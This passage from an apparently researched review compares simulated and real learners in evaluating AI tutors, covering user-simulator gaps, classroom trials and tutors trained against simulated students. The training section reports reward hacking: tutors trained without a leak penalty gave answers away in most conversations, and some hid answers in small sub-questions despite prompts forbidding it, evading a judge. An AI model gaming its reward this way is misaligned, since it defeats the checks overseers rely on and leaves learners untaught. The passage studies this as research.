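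The workers' scores from 1 to 10 also don't measure learning. They gave Phi-3 medium, a small Microsoft model, an average of only 5.7, yet 79% of them submitted a correct answer after talking to it, the highest share among the nine assistants. Llama 3.1 70B got 8.2, but only 64% of its users answered correctly. The correlation between an assistant's score and its users' success, calculated from the published averages, is only about 0.3. This figure is rough because the workers chose different problems, but it suggests that people don't necessarily do best with the tutors they like most. A correct answer at the end of a conversation doesn't prove learning either, because that would require a later test without the assistant.

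The simulator was less successful at predicting whether a particular worker would end up with the right answer. Its macro F1 was 0.61 without a profile and 0.67 with one. There may be a limit to how well a single simulated conversation can predict this, because real workers' results varied even when the problem and the assistant were the same. Among 34 such pairs of workers, scores differed by more than one point in 56%, and in 35% only one worker got the right answer.

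### Customers in four countries

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared real and simulated customers of an online shop. GPT-4o played the shop's assistant, which could look up and change orders. The customers followed written instructions, for example to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches. For both groups, a program measured success by checking whether the assistant had made the right changes and given the right information, without using ratings.

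To choose the tasks, the researchers ran each candidate five times with a simulated customer. They picked three tasks for each possible number of successes, from zero to five. People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then tried four tasks each.

The assistant's success rates on these tasks with simulated users and with Americans differed by an average of 15.1 points across the six levels of difficulty. On the tasks that had always failed in simulation, the assistant succeeded with 30.8% of the Americans. On those with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded with only 39.0%. Because the overestimates and underestimates partly cancelled out, the overall rates were closer, at 50% of the simulated attempts and 45.2% of the attempts by Americans.

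Chance, rather than the simulated customers, explains part of this gap. A task with a true success rate of 20% in simulation will still fail five times in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 33%), so another round of simulation would probably also have produced some successes on the "impossible" tasks. This effect explains less of the 21-point gap at the 60% level, though each level has only three tasks.

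The size of the gap also depended on who the customers were. These are the results for people aged 18 to 34:

| Customers | Success rate | Average gap between real and simulated rates |
|---|---|---|
| White Americans who speak Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 points |
| Black Americans who speak African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 points |
| Indians | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
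| Kenyans | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigerians | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

Across all ages, the assistant succeeded with 50.6% of the first American group and 39.4% of the second. Among those over 55, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%. The overall difference remained clear after the researchers allowed for age, education, experience with AI and the difficulty of the tasks. The differences in success between countries could be due to chance. Because the American groups differed in both race and dialect, the study can't show that the wording of the messages caused the gap between them, but a test with one standard simulated customer would have missed it.

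When Seshadri and colleagues prompted the simulator to be less polite, its results moved closer to those of Indians, Kenyans and speakers of African American Vernacular English, but further from those of Nigerians and speakers of Standard American English. The results also depended on which model played the customer. Across all 115 shop tasks, the same assistant succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A tester who used a different simulator for each assistant could mistake this difference for a difference between the assistants.

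Conversations with simulated customers also failed for different reasons than those with real people. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the assistant alone for 49% of the failures with simulated customers but only 24% of those with real people. They blamed the customer alone for 40% and 62%, respectively, often because real people misunderstood something or followed the instructions only in part. A developer who relied on the simulation would work on the assistant's errors and might neglect how it handles confused customers. This would be a more serious mistake in tutoring, where handling confusion is the assistant's job.

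Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison with a newer assistant, GPT-5.2, in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They had 451 people and 31 simulators attempt the same 165 tasks for a shop and an airline. The assistant succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. Its failure rate was therefore 36.4% with people but 22.2% with the most lenient simulator, so testing with that simulator alone would miss about two failures in five. The assistant did worse with four models trained specifically to imitate users than it did with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following complex instructions, not to more realistic behaviour.

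### Medical advice and trust in an answer

*Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions* (Bean, Payne et al., 2025) reports a study of 1,298 members of the British public. Participants read descriptions of medical situations and decided what might be wrong and what care to seek. Some could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used any source they liked.

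When the models received the descriptions directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group, while simulated participants did so in about 61%. The simulation therefore revealed part of the problem but understated how often real people failed. Bean and colleagues concluded that simulated conversations did not predict the failures they saw with people. Real participants often left out important symptoms, much as our pupil writes "63" without explaining where it came from.

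A learner also has to decide whether to believe an assistant. In Rel-A.I., a study from 2025, 50 people saw only the beginning of an AI's answer, which sounded certain, fairly certain or unsure. They then chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up themselves. The questions covered five subjects, so the study produced 15 rates of reliance. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, put the same 90 questions to language models. The table shows four of the 15 rates for two of these models:

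| Subject and wording | People | Qwen2.5 72B | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| College mathematics, certain | 90% | 55% | 43% |
| Law, certain | 83% | 2% | 33% |
| College mathematics, unsure | 15% | 1% | 14% |
| Law, unsure | 7% | 0% | 7% |

Qwen's 15 rates were in much the same order as the human ones, with a correlation of 0.87, but they were off by 30.9 points on average. Guessing the overall human average every time would have been off by only 27.2 points. Mistral Small did better, with an average error of 22.5 points. The 0.87 correlation is also less impressive than it looks, because people nearly always relied more on answers that sounded certain than on answers that sounded unsure. Predicting each rate from the human average for its wording, ignoring the subject, gives a correlation of 0.94.

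Such errors could make an assistant that worsens confusion look safe. If it confidently gives a wrong explanation, a simulated learner as sceptical as Qwen would often check it, while most real learners might accept it. However, Wang and Hu tested only open models with up to 72 billion parameters, so leading models may do better. They also had to guess which questions had appeared with which wording, because the original study did not publish this.

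### The right order and the wrong failure rate

Suppose three assistants tutor our subtraction pupil's whole class. Afterwards, 50% of the children still subtract the smaller digit from the larger with assistant A, 40% with B and 30% with C. Simulated pupils who give in easily might keep the misconception in only 10%, 8% and 6% of cases. The simulation ranks the assistants correctly but underestimates every failure rate by a factor of five. This error doesn't show up in the correlation between simulated and real rates, because multiplying all the simulated rates by five leaves the correlation unchanged.

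A developer who only wants the best of the three would still correctly choose C. But a school that accepts a failure rate of up to 15% would approve all three, although even C fails 30% of the time with real students. The simulated failure rates are also closer together, which makes them harder to tell apart. By the standard estimate used earlier, a tester would need about 390 real conversations per assistant to distinguish 50% from 40%, but about 3,200 simulated ones to distinguish 10% from 8%.

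In SimulatorArena, two AI tutors ranked in the same order with simulated students as with real people, but the gap between their scores shrank from 0.64 to 0.10. People gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 8.20 and GPT-4o mini 7.56. In the later simulated test, on problems of similar difficulty, both models scored higher, at 8.66 and 8.56. The LLM judge may account for part of this difference, since it may be more generous than people.

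The clearest evidence comes from search. Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer (*AutoSim*, 2026) studied simulated users who look for information over several turns. They had a language model judge the passages found by 12 search systems, then compared the resulting ranking of the systems with one based on official human judgements. In two of three yearly collections of conversations, the two rankings put about 63 of the 66 pairs of systems in the same order.

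The researchers also had simulated users write the search queries. In one of those two collections, real users' queries found nothing relevant on 86% of turns. On those turns, queries from a prompted simulator found something relevant 57% of the time. Queries from a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages did so only 14% of the time, so that simulator reproduced most of the failures. The systems ranked the same whoever wrote the queries, because the ranking depended on the model that judged the passages. Agreement on a ranking therefore doesn't show that simulated users behave like real ones. The "real users" were the organizers of a research competition, so ordinary people might search differently.

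Measuring a simulator's bias once and subtracting it from later results can fail, because the bias can vary with the difficulty of the task. Zerhoudi and colleagues found no detectable bias in an easier collection, where real queries worked reasonably well, so a correction based on those cases would have missed the problem in the hard ones. Similarly, a simulator that gives accurate failure rates for average pupils may not do so for those who struggle.

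There is some encouraging evidence that comparisons between assistants come out similarly with simulated users and real people. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) compared assistants that had trained with different simulators. Testing each assistant on simulators it had not trained with showed the same kind of gap between assistants as a study with people.

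Even so, a ranking is reliable only if the simulator's faults affect every assistant about equally, and the gap between two models can change greatly when real people use them. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) gave people questions on mathematics, physics and moral judgement to answer with the help of either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. The models' accuracy differed by 25 percentage points when they answered alone, but the accuracy of the people using them differed by less than 10. Users sometimes left out information the models needed and sometimes noticed a model's mistakes. Fine-tuning a simulator on some of these conversations raised the correlation between simulated and real users' accuracy on new questions by more than 0.2.

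In tutoring, such effects could reverse a ranking. Suppose assistant A is good at finding out why a pupil wrote "63", while assistant B explains borrowing more clearly but never asks about the pupil's method. A may help more real pupils, because they seldom explain their working unless asked. But if the simulated pupil volunteers its misconception, B doesn't need to ask, and the test could rank B above A.

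## What do studies with real learners show that simulations cannot?

Trials with real learners can show whether people know more after using an assistant, and whether they choose to use it at all. A simulated student usually replies to every message, and its developer or the underlying model determines what it learns from. Few trials have measured learning, but they have already revealed problems that tend not to appear in conversations with simulated students.

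### How few studies measure learning

Adak and colleagues examined 88 studies of tutoring with language models, mostly published between 2022 and August 2026. They sorted the studies into levels by the strongest claim about learners that each study's evidence supports. The fourth level requires *learning gains*, meaning that after tutoring, real people score higher on a test taken without help than they did before.

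| Level | Strongest evidence in the study | Studies at this level | Studies at this level or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Output of one component, or single replies | 12 | 88 |
| 2 | Quality of the teaching | 49 | 76 |
| 3 | Success on a task, or behaviour during tutoring | 17 | 27 |
| 4 | Learning gains of real people | 9 | 10 |
| 5 | Learning that lasts or carries over to new material | 1 | 1 |

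A judge's approval of the assistant's question about the ones column is level 2 evidence. If our subtraction pupil then solves 364 − 178 during the conversation, the study reaches level 3. It reaches level 4 only if real children improve on a test taken without the assistant, and level 5 if they can still borrow weeks later or can also borrow with decimals. So a study with only simulated students can't get past level 3.

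Some of the other 78 studies only set out to do things like build a better judge, so not all 78 failed at something they had attempted. Of the 34 that reported any result for the learner or the task, 10 measured learning. The ladder also ranks claims rather than the quality of studies, so a study at level 2 may be better run than one at level 4.

### Students who learned from an AI tutor

In autumn 2023, Greg Kestin and colleagues ran a trial with 194 Harvard physics students, described in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025). Each student had one lesson in class and another with an AI tutor, in random order. The class was a demanding comparison, because students worked on problems together before the instructor explained anything. The AI tutor used the same activities, and Kestin gave it the feedback notes prepared for the class, according to KQED. Oreopoulos and Low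 report in *One Click Away* (2026) that the students gained roughly twice as much with the AI tutor, on a test taken immediately afterwards. This is good evidence that an AI tutor can teach, but the trial covered only two lessons, with a tutor built specifically for them.

*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose models with much simpler instructions. Its 2,383 participants, mostly students aged 18 to 23, first took a test modelled on part of the GRE, an entrance exam for American graduate schools. They then spent an hour with one of 13 AI tutors, with a human tutor on a video call, or watching unrelated videos. Afterwards, they took a second test with new questions and no help.

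Scores rose by 6.2 percentage points more with the AI tutors than with the videos, or between 1.5 and 2 extra correct answers out of 27. Human tutors did 0.6 points better than the AI tutors on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 2.2 points better to 1.0 worse. Northcutt and colleagues counted any difference of up to 4.1 points as equivalent. That margin is generous, at two thirds of the AI tutors' advantage over the videos, but the interval fits well inside it. For the verbal questions alone, the results were too uncertain to establish equivalence. The study had no group that practised GRE problems without a tutor, so part of the gain may have come from practice rather than the tutor's replies.

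Expert human tutors also compared the AI tutors' lesson plans and practice problems, and a program counted teaching behaviours, such as asking for an explanation, in the conversations. Some models that did poorly on these measures still produced gains as large as human tutors did. This matters because most tests with simulated students rely on similar judgements of teaching quality.

Northcutt and colleagues suspect that speed helps explain the mismatch. The tutors' average reply time ranged from 1.9 seconds for GPT-5.4 mini to 31 seconds for GPT-5.5 Pro. In mathematics sessions, students who got faster replies wrote more messages, those who wrote more solved more practice problems correctly, and those who solved more improved more. These are only correlations, and they did not appear in verbal sessions. But a simulated student could not reveal such an effect, because it will wait half a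 minute for every reply without losing interest.

### Practice scores and what students can do alone

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, compared two chatbots based on GPT-4, then a leading model. The trial took place at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023, with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes, as PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports. Over four 90-minute sessions, some students practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, some with a version that gave hints but withheld answers, and some without AI. KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* gives the results relative to the students without AI:

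| Students practised with | Problems solved in practice | Later test without help |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% more | No difference |

Practice results alone would have supported recommending both chatbots. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, suggests that students used the ordinary chatbot as a "crutch". Asking the students would not have exposed the problem, because those who had used AI overestimated how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

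A developer can program a simulated student to learn nothing from a bare answer, as in AdaTutor. A test with such a student would probably have shown that students learn little from the ordinary chatbot. But the developer could not have predicted from that rule that the hints, which more than doubled success in practice, would bring no advantage on the test given to real learners.

A trial in five British secondary schools shows how quickly the benefit of help can shrink. In May and June 2025, Google's LearnLM team and Eedi (2025), in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, compared three kinds of help for 165 pupils aged 13 to 15. When a pupil got the first question on a topic wrong, Eedi's platform offered a written hint, a chat with a human tutor, or a chat in which LearnLM drafted the messages and a human tutor checked each one. These are the shares of pupils who succeeded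 afterwards:

| Question | Hint | Human tutor | LearnLM, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same question again | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| At least one of the further attempts on the topic | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question on the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

Pupils with a human tutor did 26 points better than those with a hint on the same question, but less than 5 points better on the next topic. A test that stops when a simulated student corrects its answer measures something close to performance on the same question, where the two kinds of tutoring look almost identical and far better than a hint.

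LearnLM's 5.5-point lead over the human tutors on the next topic is less certain than it appears in the table, because the 95% interval runs from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. The result is also little evidence of how well LearnLM can diagnose misconceptions, because the platform gave it an explanation of the misconception behind each wrong answer.

Even pupils' work on the next topic may come too soon to show what they forget. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) added a delayed test to an experiment on mathematics practice with an AI tutor. Oreopoulos and Low report that AI help improved accuracy on the next question, but that its effect on a short test a week later was small and imprecise. The most encouraging delayed results came when the software combined AI help with a requirement to get several answers right in a row. Those gains were only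 marginally significant and were mostly on material the pupils had already practised.

### Students who do not ask for help

Oreopoulos and Low tested what happens when schools give pupils an AI tutor and let them decide when to use it. Their trial covered 18 middle schools in Tennessee over two school years (2024 to 2026). The pupils were behind in mathematics and attended daily remedial sessions. In randomly chosen grades, they practised on Khan Academy, an educational website, with its AI tutor Khanmigo one click away. The other grades continued their usual remedial work, which often included other practice software.

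Pupils in the chosen grades gained about 0.06 standard deviations more per school year, enough to move a pupil from the 50th to the 52nd percentile. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from roughly zero to 0.13. The improvement was about what earlier research would predict for the same amount of practice on Khan Academy without AI. Khanmigo may still have helped a little, but the trial can't separate its effect from that of the exercises.

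Records from 563 pupils in the second year suggest why Khanmigo made so little visible difference. Nearly all of them (96%) tried it, but the typical pupil wrote to it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. These are the messages they sent:

| Kind of message | Share |
|---|---|
| Bare answer to one of Khanmigo's questions | 39.4% |
| Click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% |
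| Mathematical question or step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| Minimal reply, such as "idk", or a request for the answer | 12.6% |
| Off-task, such as a request for a joke | 9.3% |

Oreopoulos and Low point out that a bare answer may be what the tutor asked for. If our pupil answered the question about the ones column with "5 - 2", the message would probably belong in the first row, yet it would give the assistant the information it needs. But fewer than one in six messages from real students contained a question or any reasoning, while many simulated students explain their thinking as soon as the tutor asks.

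A large difference between two assistants can almost disappear when pupils rarely use them. Suppose assistant A corrects 60% of the misconceptions it discusses with pupils and assistant B corrects 40%. If pupils start a conversation after only 17% of their mistakes, A corrects about 10% of all their misconceptions and B about 7%. The assistants would differ by 20 percentage points in a test with simulated students, but by only about 3 in the school.

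Getting pupils to talk to an AI tutor may take more than putting it in front of them. In January 2026, Khan Academy made Khanmigo's chat window open automatically, but the share of sessions in which pupils wrote to it did not detectably change. LA School Report describes another AI tutoring programme in which pupils were expected to do two 30-minute sessions a week. They averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another.

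Pupils can also lose patience with good teaching. In the British trial, tutors edited or rewrote about a quarter of LearnLM's drafts, and 44% of those changes adjusted the pace to avoid exasperating the pupil. One tutor described LearnLM asking children to dig deeper after they had found the answer and wanted to leave. An LLM judge might well reward that extra question, and a simulated student would answer it.

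More conversation doesn't guarantee more learning either. Adak and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Schmucker and others in which an AI tutor increased engagement but had no significant short-term advantage over reading.

### The same chatbot with different practice problems

How much students gain may depend on parts of a course that a test of the assistant leaves out. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in a five-month Python course at ten Taipei high schools in 2025. All the students had the same chatbot, which held back answers until a student had made a real effort. A randomly chosen half worked through the problems in a fixed order, from easy to hard. For the rest, software chose each problem's difficulty, based partly on the student's attempts and conversations with the chatbot.

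On a written final exam without digital devices, the second group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher (95% interval about 0.02 to 0.28). The analysis covered 770 of the 1,047 participants, excluding people who dropped out or were flagged for cheating, among others. Chung and colleagues equate the gain with as much as six to nine months of schooling. That conversion assumes students normally gain 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations a year, which may not hold for beginners in a new subject.

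The two groups solved almost the same number of problems, but the second spent longer on them and made more attempts. An LLM judge rated the second group's conversations with the chatbot as more productive, with more requests for explanations and fewer for answers. Chung and colleagues think this extra effort explains the gain, but they can't be sure because they didn't assign effort at random. Both groups used the same chatbot, so testing it on a fixed set of problems could not have predicted the difference.

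The benefit was also uneven. Beginners gained 0.22 standard deviations, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing.

### The same assistant with simulated and real learners

The most direct check on a simulation would be to have simulated and real learners use the same assistants and compare their learning gains. Three searches of the preprint server arXiv on 6 December 2026, limited to papers from 2025 onwards, found no study that did this. The searches did not cover PubMed or the wider web, so one may exist elsewhere. SimulatorArena compared ratings from real and simulated users, but not how much they learned.

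Rumble, Zarrin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Engagement Assistant (LEA)*, tested one AI tutor with both simulated and real students. They first ran 14,143 interactions with six types of simulated student. They then offered the tutor to 41 master's students on a machine-learning course at Abertay University in Scotland, eight of whom answered a survey.

In the simulation, an LLM judge gave the tutor 0.81 for adapting its feedback, just above the target of 0.80. But only three of the eight real students agreed that it adapted appropriately when they said they were unsure. One described copying the tutor's words back to it to move the conversation along. Two students encountered repeated quiz questions, a fault the simulation had not modelled. The simulation could also be too harsh. Its judge scored the match between quiz questions and course content below target, but all eight students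 thought the questions fitted the course.

This was a very small group of volunteers, most of whom had used the tutor only once or twice, and nobody measured what they learned. Rumble and colleagues also identify a weakness that could affect larger tests. The tutor estimated students' mental effort and motivation with the same kind of formulas that generated them in the simulated students, which made its task easier with simulated students than with real ones.

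Better evidence on learning comes from an older kind of simulated student. *Model Human Learners* (MacLellan, 2025) compared test results from real and simulated students for two lesson designs, rather than two assistants. In an earlier experiment, 79 students had practised fraction problems either one type at a time or mixed together. MacLellan gave the same problems, in the same order, to copies of the Apprentice Learner, the rule-learning program.

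Mixed practice caused more errors during practice but better results on the final test, for both people and programs. The simulation therefore predicted which lesson design was better, even though practice scores favoured the other one, but it seems to have exaggerated the benefit. If practising one problem type at a time gave a 50% chance of solving a test problem, mixed practice would raise that to an estimated 70% for people and 89% for the program. The uncertainty ranges overlap (50% to 85% for people and 80% to 94% for the program), so the size of the exaggeration is unclear.

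This success doesn't extend to chat assistants, because the program can't interpret their explanations. MacLellan also made the prediction after the human results were known. A harder test would be to predict which of several assistants will teach best before any real learner has used them.

*Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) compares simulated results to surrogate endpoints in medicine, which are quick measurements, such as blood pressure, that stand in for slower outcomes, such as strokes. A drug can improve the measurement without preventing the illness. Similarly, an experiment with simulated people measures an effect on their responses, which matches the effect on real people only under certain conditions. To justify testing AI tutors this way, researchers would have to show that tutors that produce larger gains in simulated students also produce larger gains in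 children.

### What trials with people miss

Results from real learners often arrive after the assistant has changed. By the time the LearnLM team and Eedi published their trial in December 2025, Google had built LearnLM's teaching abilities into its Gemini models, and the team advised readers in a footnote to use Gemini 2.5 Pro instead. Khan Academy redesigned Khanmigo soon after the Tennessee trial ended. Northcutt and colleagues finished faster by testing people straight after the session, so they can't say what anyone remembered later. Yang and colleagues argue that the evaluation of tutors lags behind the models they run on because real students' responses are difficult to collect.

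Trials also need many people to detect differences between assistants. Most of these trials tested a single AI tutor. StudentBench tested 13, but had only about 160 sessions for each. The margin of 4.1 points was a quarter of a standard deviation, so the standard deviation of the gains was about 16 points. By the standard estimate used earlier, a study would need about 1,050 learners per tutor to detect a difference of 2 points, or somewhat fewer if it adjusted for their starting scores. Northcutt and colleagues had to invite about 70,000 students to get the 2,383 in their analysis.

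The real learners in a study may also differ from the learners a developer wants to help. The StudentBench participants were adults who could read and write English and had signed up for a paid study, so their results may not apply to children.

A trial can easily miss a failure that is rare but serious. Among the 3,617 messages that LearnLM drafted, the supervising tutors found five factual errors and nothing harmful. When an event never occurs in $n$ independent cases, a common rule puts the highest plausible rate at about $3/n$, which here gives

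$$\frac{3}{3{,}617} \approx 0.08\%$$

The true rate could therefore be as high as one harmful message in 1,200. At that rate, a national service that sent a million messages a week would send about 830 harmful ones. Messages within a conversation aren't independent, so the uncertainty is even greater. Tutors also checked every draft before pupils saw it, which made the trial safer but means it doesn't show what would have happened without them.

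## What happens when assistants are trained against simulated students?

Training an AI tutor by trial and error takes many thousands of conversations, more than a study with real learners could supply. Some researchers therefore let the tutor practise on a simulated student. They reward the tutor when the student succeeds, which makes it more likely to repeat what it said in those conversations.

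A simulator's faults matter more in training than in testing. An assistant being tested benefits from them only by chance, but during training it tries out many replies, and the reward favours any that make the simulated student succeed, whether or not they would teach a child anything. For example, the student played by GPT-OSS 120B corrected itself 96% of the time after feedback on its misconception and 93% after "try again". Suppose a tutor gets one point when this student succeeds and loses one for giving away the answer, and that a tutor who explains the mistake gives away the answer in one conversation out of 20. Explaining then averages 0.96 − 0.05 = 0.91 points and "try again" averages 0.93, so training would teach the tutor to stop explaining.

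The risk of fitting a simulated student's quirks predates language-model tutors. *Towards Scalable Adaptive Learning with Graph Neural Networks and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) warns that software trained on a simulated student to choose exercises may do this, because no student model is completely accurate. It credits Doroudi and others with looking for teaching strategies that do well across different student models.

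### A reward for solving and a penalty for telling

In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) trained a small tutor, Qwen2.5 7B, on 10,000 mathematics problems, with Llama 3.1 8B playing the student. The researchers chose problems that Llama solved in 1% to 60% of attempts, so it made real mistakes and didn't have to fake them. That gets around the competence paradox, but a language model's mistakes may not resemble a child's.

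For each problem, the training has four steps:

1. The tutor and the student hold eight separate conversations of up to 16 messages. Either the student starts with an attempt or the tutor asks for one.
2. After each conversation, the student tries the same problem several times, with the conversation still in its prompt. The share of correct answers is $r_{\text{sol}}$.
3. An LLM judge checks the conversation twice for answer leakage and twice for helpfulness. If it passes every check, $r_{\text{ped}}$ is 1, and otherwise it is 0.
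4. The software compares the rewards of the eight conversations and makes the tutor's messages in the better ones more probable.

The reward is

$$r = r_{\text{sol}} - \lambda\,(1 - r_{\text{ped}})$$

where $\lambda$ is the penalty for failing a check. Suppose our subtraction pupil solves 182 − 125 in nine attempts out of ten after a tutor writes "57", and in seven out of ten after a good explanation. Without a penalty, telling earns 0.9 and explaining earns 0.7. With a penalty of 0.5, telling earns only 0.4.

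The researchers tested the tutors on 500 new problems and had a judge from a different model family look for leaked answers:

| Tutor | Rise in the student's success rate | Conversations with a leaked answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B before training | 11.3 points | 29.3% |
| Trained, λ = 0 | 36.2 points | 89.5% |
| Trained, λ = 0.5 | 30.9 points | 25.1% |
| Trained, λ = 0.75 | 25.3 points | 10.6% |
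| Trained, λ = 1.0 | 24.7 points | 18.4% |
| Trained, λ = 1.25 | 29.1 points | 15.1% |
| Trained, λ = 1.5 | 21.2 points | 5.4% |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash | 4.3 points | 0.9% |

Without a penalty, training tripled the leaks. A penalty of 0.5 removed most of them and lowered the student's success by only about 5 points. The largest penalty cut leaks to 5% but lowered success by 15 points. The trade-off is uneven between those two settings. The tutor with a penalty of 1.25 had fewer leaks and higher student success than the one with 1.0, so chance probably explains some of the differences between neighbouring rows.

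Tutors with a low penalty also learned to give answers away in pieces, with questions such as "2+3=?", even when their prompt forbade it. A tutor could do the same with our pupil by asking "What is 50 + 7?", and a judge that only checked for the number 57 would miss it.

Training improved the tutors' style more than their diagnosis of students' mistakes. The tutor trained with a penalty of 1.25 was tested on MathTutorBench, whose scoring model was not used in training. The share of its replies preferred to a human teacher's rose from 37% to 57%, but its score for locating the student's mistake fell from 0.39 to 0.35. The reward did not directly measure whether the tutor had found the mistake.

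LearnLM had the best score for teaching quality but barely raised the simulated student's success. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues suggest that it withholds too much from students who need direct help. Or Llama, which plays the student, may gain less from questions than a child would. In the British trial, pupils did about as well with LearnLM, supervised by human tutors, as with human tutors alone. If Llama does gain less from questions, training on it would steer tutors away from questions that help real pupils.

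Llama also played the student in the final test, so some of the trained tutors' gains may come from behaviors that work only with this model. The researchers acknowledge that they used only one student model and no real learners. They add that a true measure of learning would be a delayed test of whether students can apply what they learned.

### Simulated students built from people's records

A simulated student with fewer unrealistic habits would give a tutor less to exploit. Yang and colleagues built StudentSim, a simulated student, in two stages. For each subject, they first trained a small model on the pooled records of many people (100 chess players, 200 English learners or 200 mathematics students) so that it learned their common mistakes. They then continued training a separate version on each of 60 people's own records (30 chess players, 15 English learners and 15 mathematics students).

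The first stage is necessary because one person leaves few records. The second stage has only 73 for each English learner. The researchers tested this with three chess players by replacing the pool with a single player's records repeated 100 times. The simulator then matched 46% of the player's moves, down from 51%, and found the right move after guidance 83% of the time, down from 90%.

The table compares how StudentSim and GPT-5.4 simulate the same people. It covers how closely each model's answers match those people's answers, and whether the model reaches the correct answer after guidance. For English, a match means an essay with a similar error rate and similar kinds of errors.

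| Subject | Match, GPT-5.4 | Match, StudentSim | Correct after guidance, GPT-5.4 | Correct after guidance, StudentSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| English writing | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Mathematics | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.92 |

The match in mathematics is weaker evidence than it looks. The simulator had to pick which of four answers the student had given, and 71% of the students' answers were correct. A simulator that always picked the correct answer would have scored at least 0.71, more than StudentSim did.

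The guidance results have a different problem, which is that every training example with guidance contains a person's real mistake, a tutor's message and then the correct answer. None of these thousands of examples shows a student who stayed confused after guidance. In chess and mathematics, the person never even saw the tutor's message, because a language model wrote it afterwards. After Socratic questions, which don't state the answer, the simulated mathematics students corrected 88% of the real students' mistakes, which is probably more than struggling students would correct.

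### A chess tutor trained on a simulated player

Yang and colleagues next used StudentSim to train a chess tutor. Each round starts from a real player's bad move. The tutor comments on it, the simulated player chooses a new move, and the chess engine Stockfish calculates how much better the new move is. The tutor's reward for an improvement of $d$ hundredths of a pawn is $\tanh(d/500)$, which is 0.20 for one pawn and 0.76 for five. The reward levels off so that a few huge improvements don't dominate training.

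The researchers compared three versions of the tutor. One had learned only from examples of chess guidance, and the other two had further training with either GPT-5.4 or StudentSim as the player. They used the pooled StudentSim model, so the 60 individual simulators played no part. Eight competitive chess players then rated the tutors' comments without knowing which tutor had written them. They produced 74 sets of ratings, covering 30 positions:

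| Tutor | Comments without a seriously misleading error | Quality of guidance (1–5) | Fit for a student who prefers questions (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
| Trained with GPT-5.4 | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| Trained with StudentSim | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

The tutor trained with StudentSim came first on all three measures, but the simulated player was not the only difference. Its reward also fell when a comment misdescribed the board or departed from a Socratic style, while the reward based on GPT-5.4 had neither check. These checks assess much the same qualities as the first and third columns, where the StudentSim tutor's lead was largest. In the middle column, it led the GPT-5.4 version by only 0.23 points.

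The experiment therefore shows that the complete StudentSim reward produced a better-rated tutor, but not how much the simulated player contributed. Yang and colleagues say that comparable checks are impossible with GPT-5.4 because they require access to the simulator's internal activity. However, the checks assess only the tutor's comment, so the researchers could have run them on their own model and combined the result with the score for GPT-5.4's move.

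The tutor trained with GPT-5.4 made seriously misleading errors in 21 of the 74 cases, compared with 18 for the tutor without reinforcement learning. That difference is too small to show that the training did harm. But the training could do harm, because the tutor still earns a full reward when a simulated player finds the right move despite a false explanation.

These ratings don't show whether anyone played better chess after reading the comments, which Yang and colleagues did not measure and leave to a later study. StudentBench also showed that expert opinion is an uncertain guide to learning.

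### Testing with a simulator the tutor has not met

If an assistant is tested with the same simulator and judge used in training, its score will include gains from tricks that work only on them. *LOGIGEN* (2026) shows this with a customer-service agent trained with DeepSeek V3.2 playing the customer at a low randomness setting. The agent's scores stayed high when DeepSeek also played the customer in the test. When GPT-4.1 played the customer, the agent's score on shop tasks peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply.

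A second agent trained with a more random version of the same customer. It scored lower during training, but its scores with GPT-4.1 held steady or improved, and it eventually overtook the first agent. The best settings for training and testing may therefore differ. A learner as predictable as TeachArena's suits testing but would be easier to exploit in training.

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* also checked the results with people. The researchers trained copies of a small general assistant in the same way except for the simulated user. In one case, a language model played the user from a prompt. In the other, they had fine-tuned the same model on real users' messages. The table shows LLM judges' scores out of 100, including scores with a third simulator that neither assistant had met:

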